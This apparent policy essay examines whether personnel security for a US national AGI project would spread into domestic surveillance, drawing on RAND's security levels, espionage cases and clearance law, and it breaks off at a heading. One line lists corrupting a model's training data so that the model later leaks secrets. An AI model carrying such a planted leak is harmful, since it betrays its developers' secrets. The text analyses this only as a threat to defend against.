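# Personnel Security for a National AGI Project and the Risk of Domestic Surveillance

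## The argument, and where a national AGI project stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some American writers, and one commission that advises Congress, propose that the federal government take charge of building it, or predict that it will. Their model is the Manhattan Project, the secret US Army program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A national AGI project is an effort of this kind, led or controlled by the state. Its supporters are mostly concerned about China. They expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a large military advantage, and they fear that China will reach it by theft.

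A spy could steal model weights or algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how for building better models, which researchers hold in code, in documents and in their heads. Good computer security does much to protect weights but little to stop one researcher from explaining an insight to another in conversation.

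This is the reason for the interest in personnel security, the measures an organization uses to decide whom to trust with secrets and to check that they stay trustworthy. The US government already has several. A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may receive classified information. Continuous vetting runs automated checks of records on cleared people throughout their service, instead of reviewing them every few years. An insider-threat program looks for staff who may steal, leak or sabotage. Compartmentalization limits each person to the secrets their job requires. Loyalty screening is more intrusive because it checks a person's political beliefs, associations or allegiance as a condition of work.

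The fear that a national AGI project would end in domestic surveillance depends on five steps:

1. AGI secrets are worth a great power's best espionage.
2. Stopping that espionage means controlling people as well as computers.
3. Controlling people means clearances, questions about loyalty, and monitoring.
4. Systems of that sort outgrow the group for which a government built them.
5. So a race that the United States enters to protect a free society makes that society less free.

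Each step can fail on its own. China might do nearly as well by hiring good people and reading published papers. Insights might go out of date so fast that a leak does little harm, in which case security would mostly mean guarding the computers. A government might look into a researcher's debts and foreign ties without ever asking about politics. A screening system might stay confined to the project for decades. The last step also makes an implicit comparison, because "less free" has to mean less free than some alternative. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead in AI would end with China coercing the United States can accept the first four steps and still think the loss of freedom is worth accepting.

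A five-step argument like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If, for illustration, each step has an 80 percent chance of being true given the steps before it, the whole argument has about a one in three chance (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). But each step can be partly true, so there can still be harm even if the argument doesn't fully hold. For example, the researchers would still live under the screening even if it never spread to anyone else.

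### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the idea in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the fourth part, *The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He calls this a forecast more than a recommendation, though he plainly thinks the alternatives are worse. Much of his case is about security, which he thinks is enough on its own to make a government project necessary. He argues that once China makes stealing model weights its top intelligence priority, no private company can keep it out without the intelligence agencies, and that their help comes with tight control of the researchers, up to "constant monitoring".

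He has in mind a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and government, like the Pentagon's arrangements with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and doesn't expect the Army to employ the researchers. Whether the researchers work for the Army or a private company matters less for personnel security than it might seem, because engineers at a private contractor also need clearances to work on classified aircraft.

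Aschenbrenner also answers the fifth step. In Situational Awareness, he writes that courts, the Constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He would add Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he wants it to know about this one. This is a serious reply to the worry about who commands the AI, but less of a reply to the worry about the staff, because a general who refuses an illegal order does not help a researcher who loses a clearance over a friendship.

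In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially endorsed a national AGI project, recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes the recommendation as one sign of how far the nuclear analogy has displaced the dozens of others people have tried for AI. Another sign is that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

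The most detailed plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI. It reports on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with intelligence officers, special forces operators, AI researchers, constitutional lawyers and others. It concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which most of the writers cited here expect to follow soon after AGI. It concludes that the Chinese state has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. That may be right, but it rests largely on the judgment of unnamed people, so an outsider can't check it.

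The Harrises are more persuasive on why staff matter. Researchers told them that a single algorithmic insight might let a rival train a leading model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could pass it to another in a ten-minute conversation. Their public example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers, by the Harrises' estimate, got a more than tenfold gain from three conceptually simple techniques. This shows that very valuable ideas can be very small. But DeepSeek developed the techniques in China and published them, which suggests that China can produce insights of this value itself and so has less to gain from spying.

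Harris and Harris openly call some of the protective measures "privacy-violating activities". They expect constitutional obstacles and warn that falling behind because security has slowed the research is as bad as falling behind because of theft. They also ask for oversight strong enough to keep any one person or group from using superintelligence unchecked. The third step of the argument, or much of it, therefore comes from people who favor the project.

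### What the critics argue

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the fullest case that a race to superintelligence would damage the democracy it is meant to defend. They accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this creates three dangers. First, a rival that believes the premise has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Second, loss of control becomes more dangerous, because the system is by assumption stronger than any army, and more likely, because so large an advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop safeguards. Third, even if the project avoids both, the few people who control the system would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, making a coup far easier. They think racing makes this third danger worse, since the work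 would go ahead quickly, in secret and without public input.

Surveillance plays a very small part in this argument. Katzke and Futerman mention "intense surveillance" in a passage on espionage, alongside air-gapping (keeping computers off outside networks), as an expensive precaution that might put off talented researchers. They treat it as a hindrance to the race, not as a danger to liberty. A shorter version of the paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), comes a little closer by tying the loss of democratic oversight to the "security requirements of a crash program". But the harm it describes is that the public finds out too late, and it does not mention surveillance of staff.

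The distinction matters because either argument could hold without the other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, the threat to freedom comes from the power of the finished AI, and it would exist even if the project never ran a background check. The surveillance argument could hold even if the AI turned out to be merely useful, as long as officials had been frightened enough to build the screening first.

The paper does bear on whether strict security is worth having. Katzke and Futerman write that if espionage succeeds, rivals keep pace with the American project, and if it fails, they may turn to force. Even perfect vetting might therefore only replace one danger with another. But this dilemma is too simple, because most real security delays espionage rather than stopping it or failing outright. A year's delay may be quite valuable to the American project without giving rivals enough reason to go to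 war.

Their own solution is an agreement with China not to build superintelligence. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which both sides most prefer joint restraint but each would rather race if the other does. In their illustration, interpreted to fit this definition, each country gets 10 from joint restraint and 1 from a joint race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above one in nine. That threshold is low, but it depends on assumed payoffs. For anyone who values a sole American lead above joint restraint, the game is different, and a small amount of trust no longer helps.

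An agreement would also change how a government ought to regard a researcher who tells outsiders what the laboratory is doing. In a secret race, that researcher is an insider threat, but Katzke and Futerman list whistleblowing among the ways to verify that a country is complying with an agreement.

Others accept a large national effort but object to the secrecy. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program as a model because it was public and civilian. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that secret, centralized development would concentrate power and feed public suspicion, and that attempts to contain AGI knowledge will probably fail. Yet they also describe the most expensive models as national assets that need protection from theft. Even a project modeled on Apollo would therefore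 have to restrict some access and decide who receives it.

None of these authors argues for all five steps. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises assert the first three and accept them for the sake of security. The critics hold something like the fifth, but they base it on secrecy and concentrated power. Neither side argues for the fourth step, that screening expands beyond its first targets, which has to be judged mostly from history.

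### Where things stand in December 2026

On the public evidence, the United States has no national AGI project. A secret one is hard to rule out, although Katzke and Futerman point out that data centers of the necessary size are difficult to hide.

The program that sounds most like a national AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and which officials compare to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. According to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, in July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, quantum computing and new materials. Universities lead 168 of the projects, and federal commitments exceed $5 billion. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years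 by using AI in research, not to build AGI.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals more directly with the companies that might build AGI. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but they may also decline, and the order expressly creates no power to require a license or preclearance.

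This changes almost nothing for the staff of AI companies. The Federal Register document mentions insider risk once, among the protections for models that companies share with the government, and no provision requires a company's researchers to hold clearances. But agencies may share the results of the classified tests with developers, and someone at the company needs a clearance to read any result that is itself classified.

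The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), reads the order as voluntary in form but as the start of a lasting institutional structure. That structure is already rather opaque, so the secrecy that critics expect of a national project can evidently begin without one. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported in September that the administration had finished the framework by early August and had not published it. Companies don't have to disclose whether they take part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review.

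Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 to make the reviews compulsory. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, before release or after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill went to two House committees and lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first. If it became law, companies would still be in charge of building the models. One reason Gottheimer gave for government review is that outside testing organizations lack the necessary clearances.

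Other measures deal with theft directly. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a Senate bill that would have the NSA look for weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue guidance against foreign theft. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that in November the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose job includes keeping foreign actors from compromising American AI. Guidance and a task force are a long way from state control of AGI research, but there is still time for that within Aschenbrenner's window, which runs through 2028.

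Politics could push either way. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools among the subjects the party and its allies plan to investigate. They also recount an October New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. If those officials are right, China targeted a person, much as the second step of the argument would suggest. According to Lau and colleagues, the push in Congress was for investigations and stricter controls on chip exports.

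## What stopping foreign spies would demand of the staff

The weights of a leading AI model fill terabytes of storage, and almost nobody who works with the model needs to read them. Researchers and customers need the model's answers, which a guarded server can supply without releasing the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) bases its framework for protecting weights on this fact. A company can keep all copies on a few machines, let staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, and, at the framework's stricter security levels, add hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to extract one terabyte.

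At the same speed, a page describing a new training technique takes about a fortieth of a second to send out. A researcher who has read the page can also just remember it.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's framework to this harder problem. They see no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how difficult it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It changed the field, yet participants in their workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Securing computers protects such an idea only partly, because anyone who understands it could also reveal it.

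How much protection is worthwhile depends on what a thief can do with the secret. Stolen weights are useful immediately. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. At that pace, the tenfold gain that the Harrises' sources attribute to a single insight equals about two years of ordinary progress, and it could be leaked in one conversation. But a rival may find the same technique independently, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks. They don't estimate the damage from any particular theft, so their work helps show what security would require, but is much less help in judging whether it is worthwhile.

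### How RAND built its levels

RAND's insight security levels are based on expert judgment. In May 2025 RAND held a workshop in San Francisco with 20 experts, half in person and half through worksheets, and it interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts rated whether each of five classes of attacker could carry out each method of theft, and whether security measures could stop it. RAND compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted its draft levels where they were too weak or too strong.

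This is a reasonable way to study attacks that companies and intelligence services keep quiet about, but nobody tested the levels against real thefts. The panel also leaned heavily toward security, with four members with expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in attacks by human spies, but only one in AI research. Such a panel can judge how a spy might recruit an engineer, but is less well placed to judge how much research slows when colleagues can't talk to each other.

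Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or methods of theft, in nine categories. They take 38 of them from the earlier work on weights, including hacking, bribery, laptop theft and even military takeover. The six new ones are:

- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through friendly conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
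- hidden recorders and cameras inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Most of these would be of little use for stealing a file of several terabytes, but some can be used to steal insights without much skill. In a 2016 experiment they cite, testers tried to obtain sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking around, and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones. Overall, they considered human spying the most serious category of threat.

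Vetting staff does not prevent some of the other ways secrets can leak. For instance, an AI coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may show a secret technique to an employee who is not allowed to see it.

### What each level means for the staff

Each security level matches one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. At level 1, staff sign a confidentiality agreement that covers insights and little else changes for them, but the higher levels change much more.

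| Level | Attacker | Main additions for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Exit procedures that end access and recover devices; security training; protection for whistleblowers; sharing of sensitive research only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | A crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee | Background screening of new hires; software that learns each user's normal behavior and flags departures from it; random checks of workspaces and devices; formal compartments |
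| ISL4 | A standard operation by a leading intelligence service, with about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Surveillance that covers the content of communications; reporting of relationships; approval of foreign travel; review of publications and social media; searches at the exit |
| ISL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Clearances under a single national system; no remote work; tighter travel limits; possibly living quarters on site |

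Up to level 3, most of the measures concern how people handle the employer's files and devices. The background check goes beyond that, but many ordinary employers run one too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the burden to what defense contractors and other regulated industries already accept.

At level 4, security measures extend into employees' private lives. The surveillance program combines records of building entries, trips to risky places, unusual meetings, and communications, including their content and metadata (who contacted whom, and when). It is unclear from the description whether this covers private accounts as well as company ones, which would matter greatly to staff. Those with access to the most sensitive insights must also disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. A researcher might therefore have to tell the security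 office about a new partner or a cousin in Shanghai.

Level 5 limits access to people within one national clearance system, such as cleared Americans, and rules out routine sharing with foreign colleagues. This excludes some people because of their nationality, however trustworthy they are. Staff may not discuss insights outside approved areas, even in private conversation. The stated reasons for on-site housing are that it limits unsupervised contact with outsiders and allows "more continuous oversight". Researchers living there would be under their employer's oversight both at work and at home.

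The same work shows the effect on research through a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how her choices affect another team's secret training recipe. Without any compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 3, she gets a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people oversee its physical transfer to her. This protects the recipe from a spy on Dr. Chen's team, but it also prevents her from noticing anything in it that its inventors missed.

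None of these levels includes a question about political beliefs. The panel could have asked for loyalty screening, so this is some evidence that protecting AGI secrets doesn't require it. But one of RAND's examples is Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba because of her political convictions, and a security officer who studies her case will want to know what the staff believe. The screening at level 3 is for "potential insider threats or other risks", which is vague enough to let that officer ask.

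RAND describes its framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive", so it is not recommending any of these measures for AI companies. The framework sets out what an organization would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and leaves the organization to decide which insights deserve that protection. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Even the strictest measures would not guarantee success. RAND defines level 5 as a system that one could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority operations, and calls clearances an imperfect defense against planted employees.

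But a national AGI project can't easily choose a low security level. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run level 4 operations more than 100 times a year. If China values AGI secrets as highly as the project's supporters think, level 3 security would be designed for weaker attackers than the project would face. So the supporters' own view of the threat implies the intrusive measures.

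The experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying were among the main risks to insights. Both sides of the debate mostly accepted that the need for strong security was real and that it would be very expensive, but they disagreed about how much a particular organization should give up for it. More facts about spying would help only a little to resolve this, because the answer also depends on how much the insights are worth and how much research the restrictions would prevent.

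Much of this burden comes from protecting insights, as the lighter measures for protecting weights show. RAND based those measures on interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialized in insider threats. At level 2, the main measures for staff are regular security training, monitoring software on devices that reach the secure network, and drills that identify careless employees. At level 3, RAND adds an insider-threat program and tells employees that the company monitors their use of the weights. A central aim at this level is to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, which is workable because most staff can do their jobs without it. A company that tried to restrict insights in the same way would have to keep its own researchers from learning how its models work.

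### What supporters of the project ask for

Aschenbrenner wants most of what RAND's level 5 requires. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he asks for strict vetting, clearances, constant monitoring, rigid separation of secrets, and work inside the kind of secure facility the government uses for classified material. He also wants regular integrity tests, which check whether employees follow the rules when they could break them, and much less freedom to leave. That last demand goes beyond anything in RAND's levels. It makes some sense, because researchers who resign take their insights with them, but a security rule would then limit people's choice of employer.

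Aschenbrenner also compares AI companies to trading firms, which keep their advantage without help from the state even though an employee could give away their secrets in an hour's conversation. He uses this to argue that AI companies could protect their secrets much better right now, though he still thinks only the government can stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Such a service can threaten an employee's family or plant a recruit years in advance, which a rival trading firm can't do. But the comparison also supports a milder approach, because if insights lose their value quickly, a trading firm's methods might provide most of the delay that matters.

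The Harrises have a harder problem, since they believe that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, screening people as they join the project would come too late. A project that took over the companies' research teams would have to investigate people who already know the insights, and dismissing a suspect wouldn't undo a leak. The privacy-violating measures that the Harrises accept would therefore apply first to people who joined a private company and never agreed to government vetting.

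### Three cases

How intrusive the measures need to be also depends on how real thieves operate. Public cases are a skewed sample, because they include only people who were caught, and professional spies probably leave fewer traces. But the cases still offer a rough test of which measures would have helped.

#### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and permanent US resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began taking confidential files three years later. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes charges that he copied material into Apple's Notes app, converted it to PDFs and uploaded it to his personal cloud account. At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. These pages contain know-how for training large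 models, though they concern the machines more than the algorithms.

A jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports his reason, which was that no rational jury could conclude from the evidence that Ding "knew or intended" at the time of the thefts that they would benefit the Chinese government. The judge also found the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

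Ding is appealing the remaining convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned his business network, but the sanctions don't establish what prosecutors failed to prove on the espionage counts. So far, his case shows that an employee can take valuable AI secrets to start a business in China, but not that the Chinese government sent him.

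Level 3 measures would probably have caught Ding much earlier. They include limits on copying and pasting, software that looks for attempts to move sensitive data out, and alerts when an employee's file use changes. Google noticed some of the uploads in December 2023, but by then Ding had spent about a year copying files. When an investigator confronted him, he reportedly claimed that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Closer follow-up might have helped as much as any new surveillance.

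The more intrusive measures would have had mixed results. Screening in 2019 would have come three years before the first theft. A level 4 rule on relationships would have required him to report his ties to two Chinese companies, which he concealed from Google. The rule might still have been useful, because an employer can dismiss someone for a false report without proving theft. Travel approval could have drawn attention to his trips to China, during which he had someone else scan his badge to make it look as if he were at the office. The level 5 clearance requirement would almost certainly have kept him out, but it would also have excluded nearly every other noncitizen.

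#### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, remain unproven. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* describes the complaint. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had no permission to enter the room, that cameras showed him checking behind the television on October 5, and that security staff found a second recorder in his bag that day. The FBI arrested him four days later. He is charged with unlawful interception of conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He is not charged with espionage, and the complaint does not establish that the Saudi government took part.

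Later in October, prosecutors alleged in a court memorandum that a member of the Saudi royal family had urged Alfozan over WhatsApp to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he was about to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If true, this makes a foreign motive more plausible, but it wouldn't prove that anyone in Saudi Arabia ordered or received the recording, since people also move home for better jobs. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that OpenAI has found no sign that he improperly accessed weights or source code.

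In The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, calls the case a demonstration of why the race for superintelligence is a matter of national security, though it has not yet gone to trial. An accusation can increase support for stricter security even if the defendant is later acquitted.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan used one of the six methods RAND had added to its list two months earlier. Finding the recorder did not require reading anyone's private messages. RAND's level 3 measures for protecting weights already include routine sweeps for unauthorized devices. A locked door would also have stopped an employee with no business in the room. Prosecutors also say he used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and the whereabouts of executives. Behavioral monitoring at level 3 might have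 flagged those searches, though many innocent employees also look up meeting rooms.

The evidence of his alleged plans was in his WhatsApp messages and his wife's chatbot account, which investigators say he used to research how to build the recorder. To find it in advance, OpenAI or the government would have had to monitor his personal phone and his wife's account. Surveillance strict enough to catch an employee this way would therefore include his family.

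High pay gave OpenAI only limited protection. According to the memorandum, Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and received $2.2 million in equity when he joined. A foreign intelligence service with RAND's level 4 budget of $10 million could pay almost four times the sum of those amounts. But prosecutors say he refused to leave for Saudi Arabia until his stock vested, so the equity may at least have delayed him.

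#### Nvidia's chief executive

The reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with a customer's former executive, an alleged Chinese asset, are even weaker evidence. A newspaper made the officials' conclusion about this man public, and no court has tested it. Even if the conclusion is correct, a close relationship with him doesn't show that Huang knew he was an asset or revealed anything.

Monitoring Nvidia's engineers would have missed this relationship, because it involved the head of the company. A rule requiring people to report their relationships would have had to cover Huang, and his report would have looked unremarkable, since chief executives are supposed to know their customers. The relationship looks dangerous only to someone who knows about the other man's alleged work for China. A company usually can't discover that itself, so Aschenbrenner is right on this point that it needs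 the intelligence agencies. But it needs them to warn it about one person, which they could do without monitoring the whole staff, as long as someone at the company has the clearance to receive the warning.

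## How clearances decide who may work on the secrets

RAND's level 5 requires a security clearance, and in the United States a clearance decision considers the applicant's allegiance as well as her debts and relatives. A project that adopted the existing clearance system would therefore assess allegiance too, even though RAND's levels don't include a check of political beliefs.

Suppose an engineer trains models at an American AI company. She was born in Shanghai, became a US citizen six years ago and calls her parents in China every week. The government then takes control of her company's most advanced research and classifies it as top secret.

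### From sponsor to decision

A company employee can't apply for a clearance on her own. A federal agency or a contractor has to sponsor her by stating that her job requires access to classified information. If she stays at her company, the company also needs a facility clearance. Before granting one, officials examine the company's foreign ownership and clear its senior managers.

She then completes Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages on which it is a crime to lie. She lists her homes and jobs over the past ten years, and her foreign travel and close foreign contacts over the past seven. She also answers questions about debts, drug use, arrests, mental health and membership of groups dedicated to terrorism or the violent overthrow of the government.

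The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most federal background investigations, compares an applicant's answers on the security questionnaire with police, court and credit records. For a top secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues, neighbors and former spouses.

An official called an adjudicator then judges the file under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since 2017. The directive has 13 guidelines, lettered A to M: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. The adjudicator weighs good and bad facts together, so a debt that an applicant is paying off on schedule may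 not matter. But under the directive any doubt counts against the applicant, who can therefore be denied a clearance even if the adjudicator thinks she is probably trustworthy.

An applicant who is denied a clearance normally receives written reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and can reply and appeal, with a lawyer at her own expense. If she works for a contractor, she can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and question witnesses there. This protection followed the Supreme Court's decision in Greene v. McElroy (1959).

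About 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, and officials have since continued to cite a figure of more than four million. In early 2025, even the fastest 90 percent of top secret clearance cases took up to about eight months on average from start to finish, a long time in a field where some insights give an advantage for only weeks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that the existing hiring and clearance mechanisms can't bring in outside AI experts as fast as a national security crisis would require. A government that badly wanted an AGI project would probably move its researchers to the front of the line and give many of them interim clearances, so their wait would likely be shorter than average.

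Agencies publish little about denials, but most estimates put them at a few percent of completed cases. That rate understates how many people the system keeps out, because some applicants withdraw or lose their sponsor while they wait, and others never apply because they expect to fail.

### When a security question becomes a loyalty question

Foreign influence, Guideline B, would probably cause the engineer the most trouble. Her parents live under a government that could threaten them to pressure her. An adjudicator can accept that she is completely loyal and still deny her a clearance for this reason, though her home, career and friends in America count in her favor.

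Guideline E, personal conduct, covers dishonesty, poor judgment and unwillingness to follow rules. A common problem under it is leaving something off the questionnaire. The guideline also covers breaking a written commitment to an employer, so a researcher who once violated a confidentiality agreement to warn the public about an unsafe model might have to defend that decision to an adjudicator.

These two guidelines are mostly about whether someone could pressure her into betraying secrets or she is too careless to keep them. Guideline A is about whether she would want to betray them. The directive states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators look for signs of disloyalty. One sign is "association or sympathy" with people or organizations that use violence or other illegal means to influence the government or to prevent officials from doing their jobs.

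The current system already includes some loyalty screening, because Guideline A, which covers allegiance, considers an applicant's associations and sympathies. It is narrower than a test of opinions, because the group in question must use or advocate illegal means, and an applicant can answer that she supported only its lawful aims. Allegiance cases are rare, and money problems are a far more common reason for denial. But a national AGI project could make Guideline A matter more. Some activists have blocked the doors of AI companies. If the people inside worked for the government, the same protest would be an illegal attempt to keep officials from doing their jobs, and an engineer who sympathized with the protesters might have an allegiance problem.

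The FBI has already shown how this can go wrong. In 2022 it cited Guideline A when it suspended the clearance of Marcus Allen, an employee who had sent colleagues material questioning the official account of the January 6 attack on the Capitol. It restored his clearance in 2024 and gave him back pay. In another review under the existing 13 guidelines, FBI investigators asked an employee's colleagues whether the employee had voiced support for Donald Trump or objected to Covid vaccination, according to documents that the group Empower Oversight published in 2024.

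### What courts will review

If the engineer loses her appeal and then her job, a court will probably not help her, mainly because of Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine facility in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose convictions, and a past drinking problem, then fired him because his job required one. He asked the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, to decide whether the denial was justified.

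The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board had no authority to decide this. It described a clearance as a prediction about someone's future conduct that the responsible agency was best placed to make, and wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance." The board could still check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

Egan concerned an administrative board, but lower courts have generally applied its reasoning to their own review, even in many discrimination suits. The Court did leave Congress free to provide for review, and later in 1988, in Webster v. Doe, it allowed constitutional claims by a man the CIA had dismissed after he disclosed that he was gay. So the engineer could argue in court that the government punished her for her speech, but she would have much less chance of winning by arguing that it had misjudged her.

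### The revocations of 2025

President Trump openly used clearances against his opponents in 2025. On his first day back in office, he revoked the clearances of 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In March, he signed a memorandum taking away access to classified information from Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer for government whistleblowers. He also penalized several law firms that had employed or represented his adversaries, including by ordering agencies to suspend their staff's clearances.

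Chris Krebs's case most closely resembles the situation of an AI company. Krebs led the federal cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election and publicly defended the election as secure. In an April 2025 memorandum, Trump revoked his clearance and told agencies to suspend those of people at organizations associated with him, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked. The memorandum contained no accusations against individual colleagues. Krebs resigned within days. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, but nearly every researcher at a national AGI project would hold one, so a similar order could stop an entire laboratory's work.

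In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced the revocation of 37 more clearances. One belonged to Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist and AI expert at the NSA. By revoking his clearance, the government gave up some of the expertise a national AGI project would need.

Four law firms (Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey) sued, and between May and June 2025 four trial judges ruled the orders against them unconstitutional. The government had relied on Egan, but the judges broadly answered that Egan protects judgments about whether a particular person can keep secrets, and that nobody had made such a judgment about each of the firms' lawyers. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali barred the government from enforcing the March memorandum against Zaid while his case continued, but left it free to revoke Zaid's clearance on other grounds through the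 ordinary process.

The administration appealed, and trial rulings don't bind other courts. Even if higher courts uphold all of these rulings, the rulings would mostly protect people whose punishment is public and explicit, as it was when Trump wrote down his reasons. If an agency revoked the engineer's clearance for political reasons but cited her parents in Shanghai, a judge would have great difficulty distinguishing that from a real security decision, and Egan would discourage the judge from trying.

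A company may also decide not to fight. The law firm Paul Weiss promised $40 million in free legal work, and the government withdrew the order against it. An AI company that depended on the government for both its contracts and its staff's clearances would have an even stronger reason to settle.

The 2025 orders are evidence that a president can use clearances to punish people, and researchers who criticized the project in public would have good reason to worry about this. The orders are much weaker evidence that ordinary applicants face political tests, because they named only about a hundred of some four million clearance holders and came from the top of the government, bypassing the usual adjudicators.

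### Citizenship

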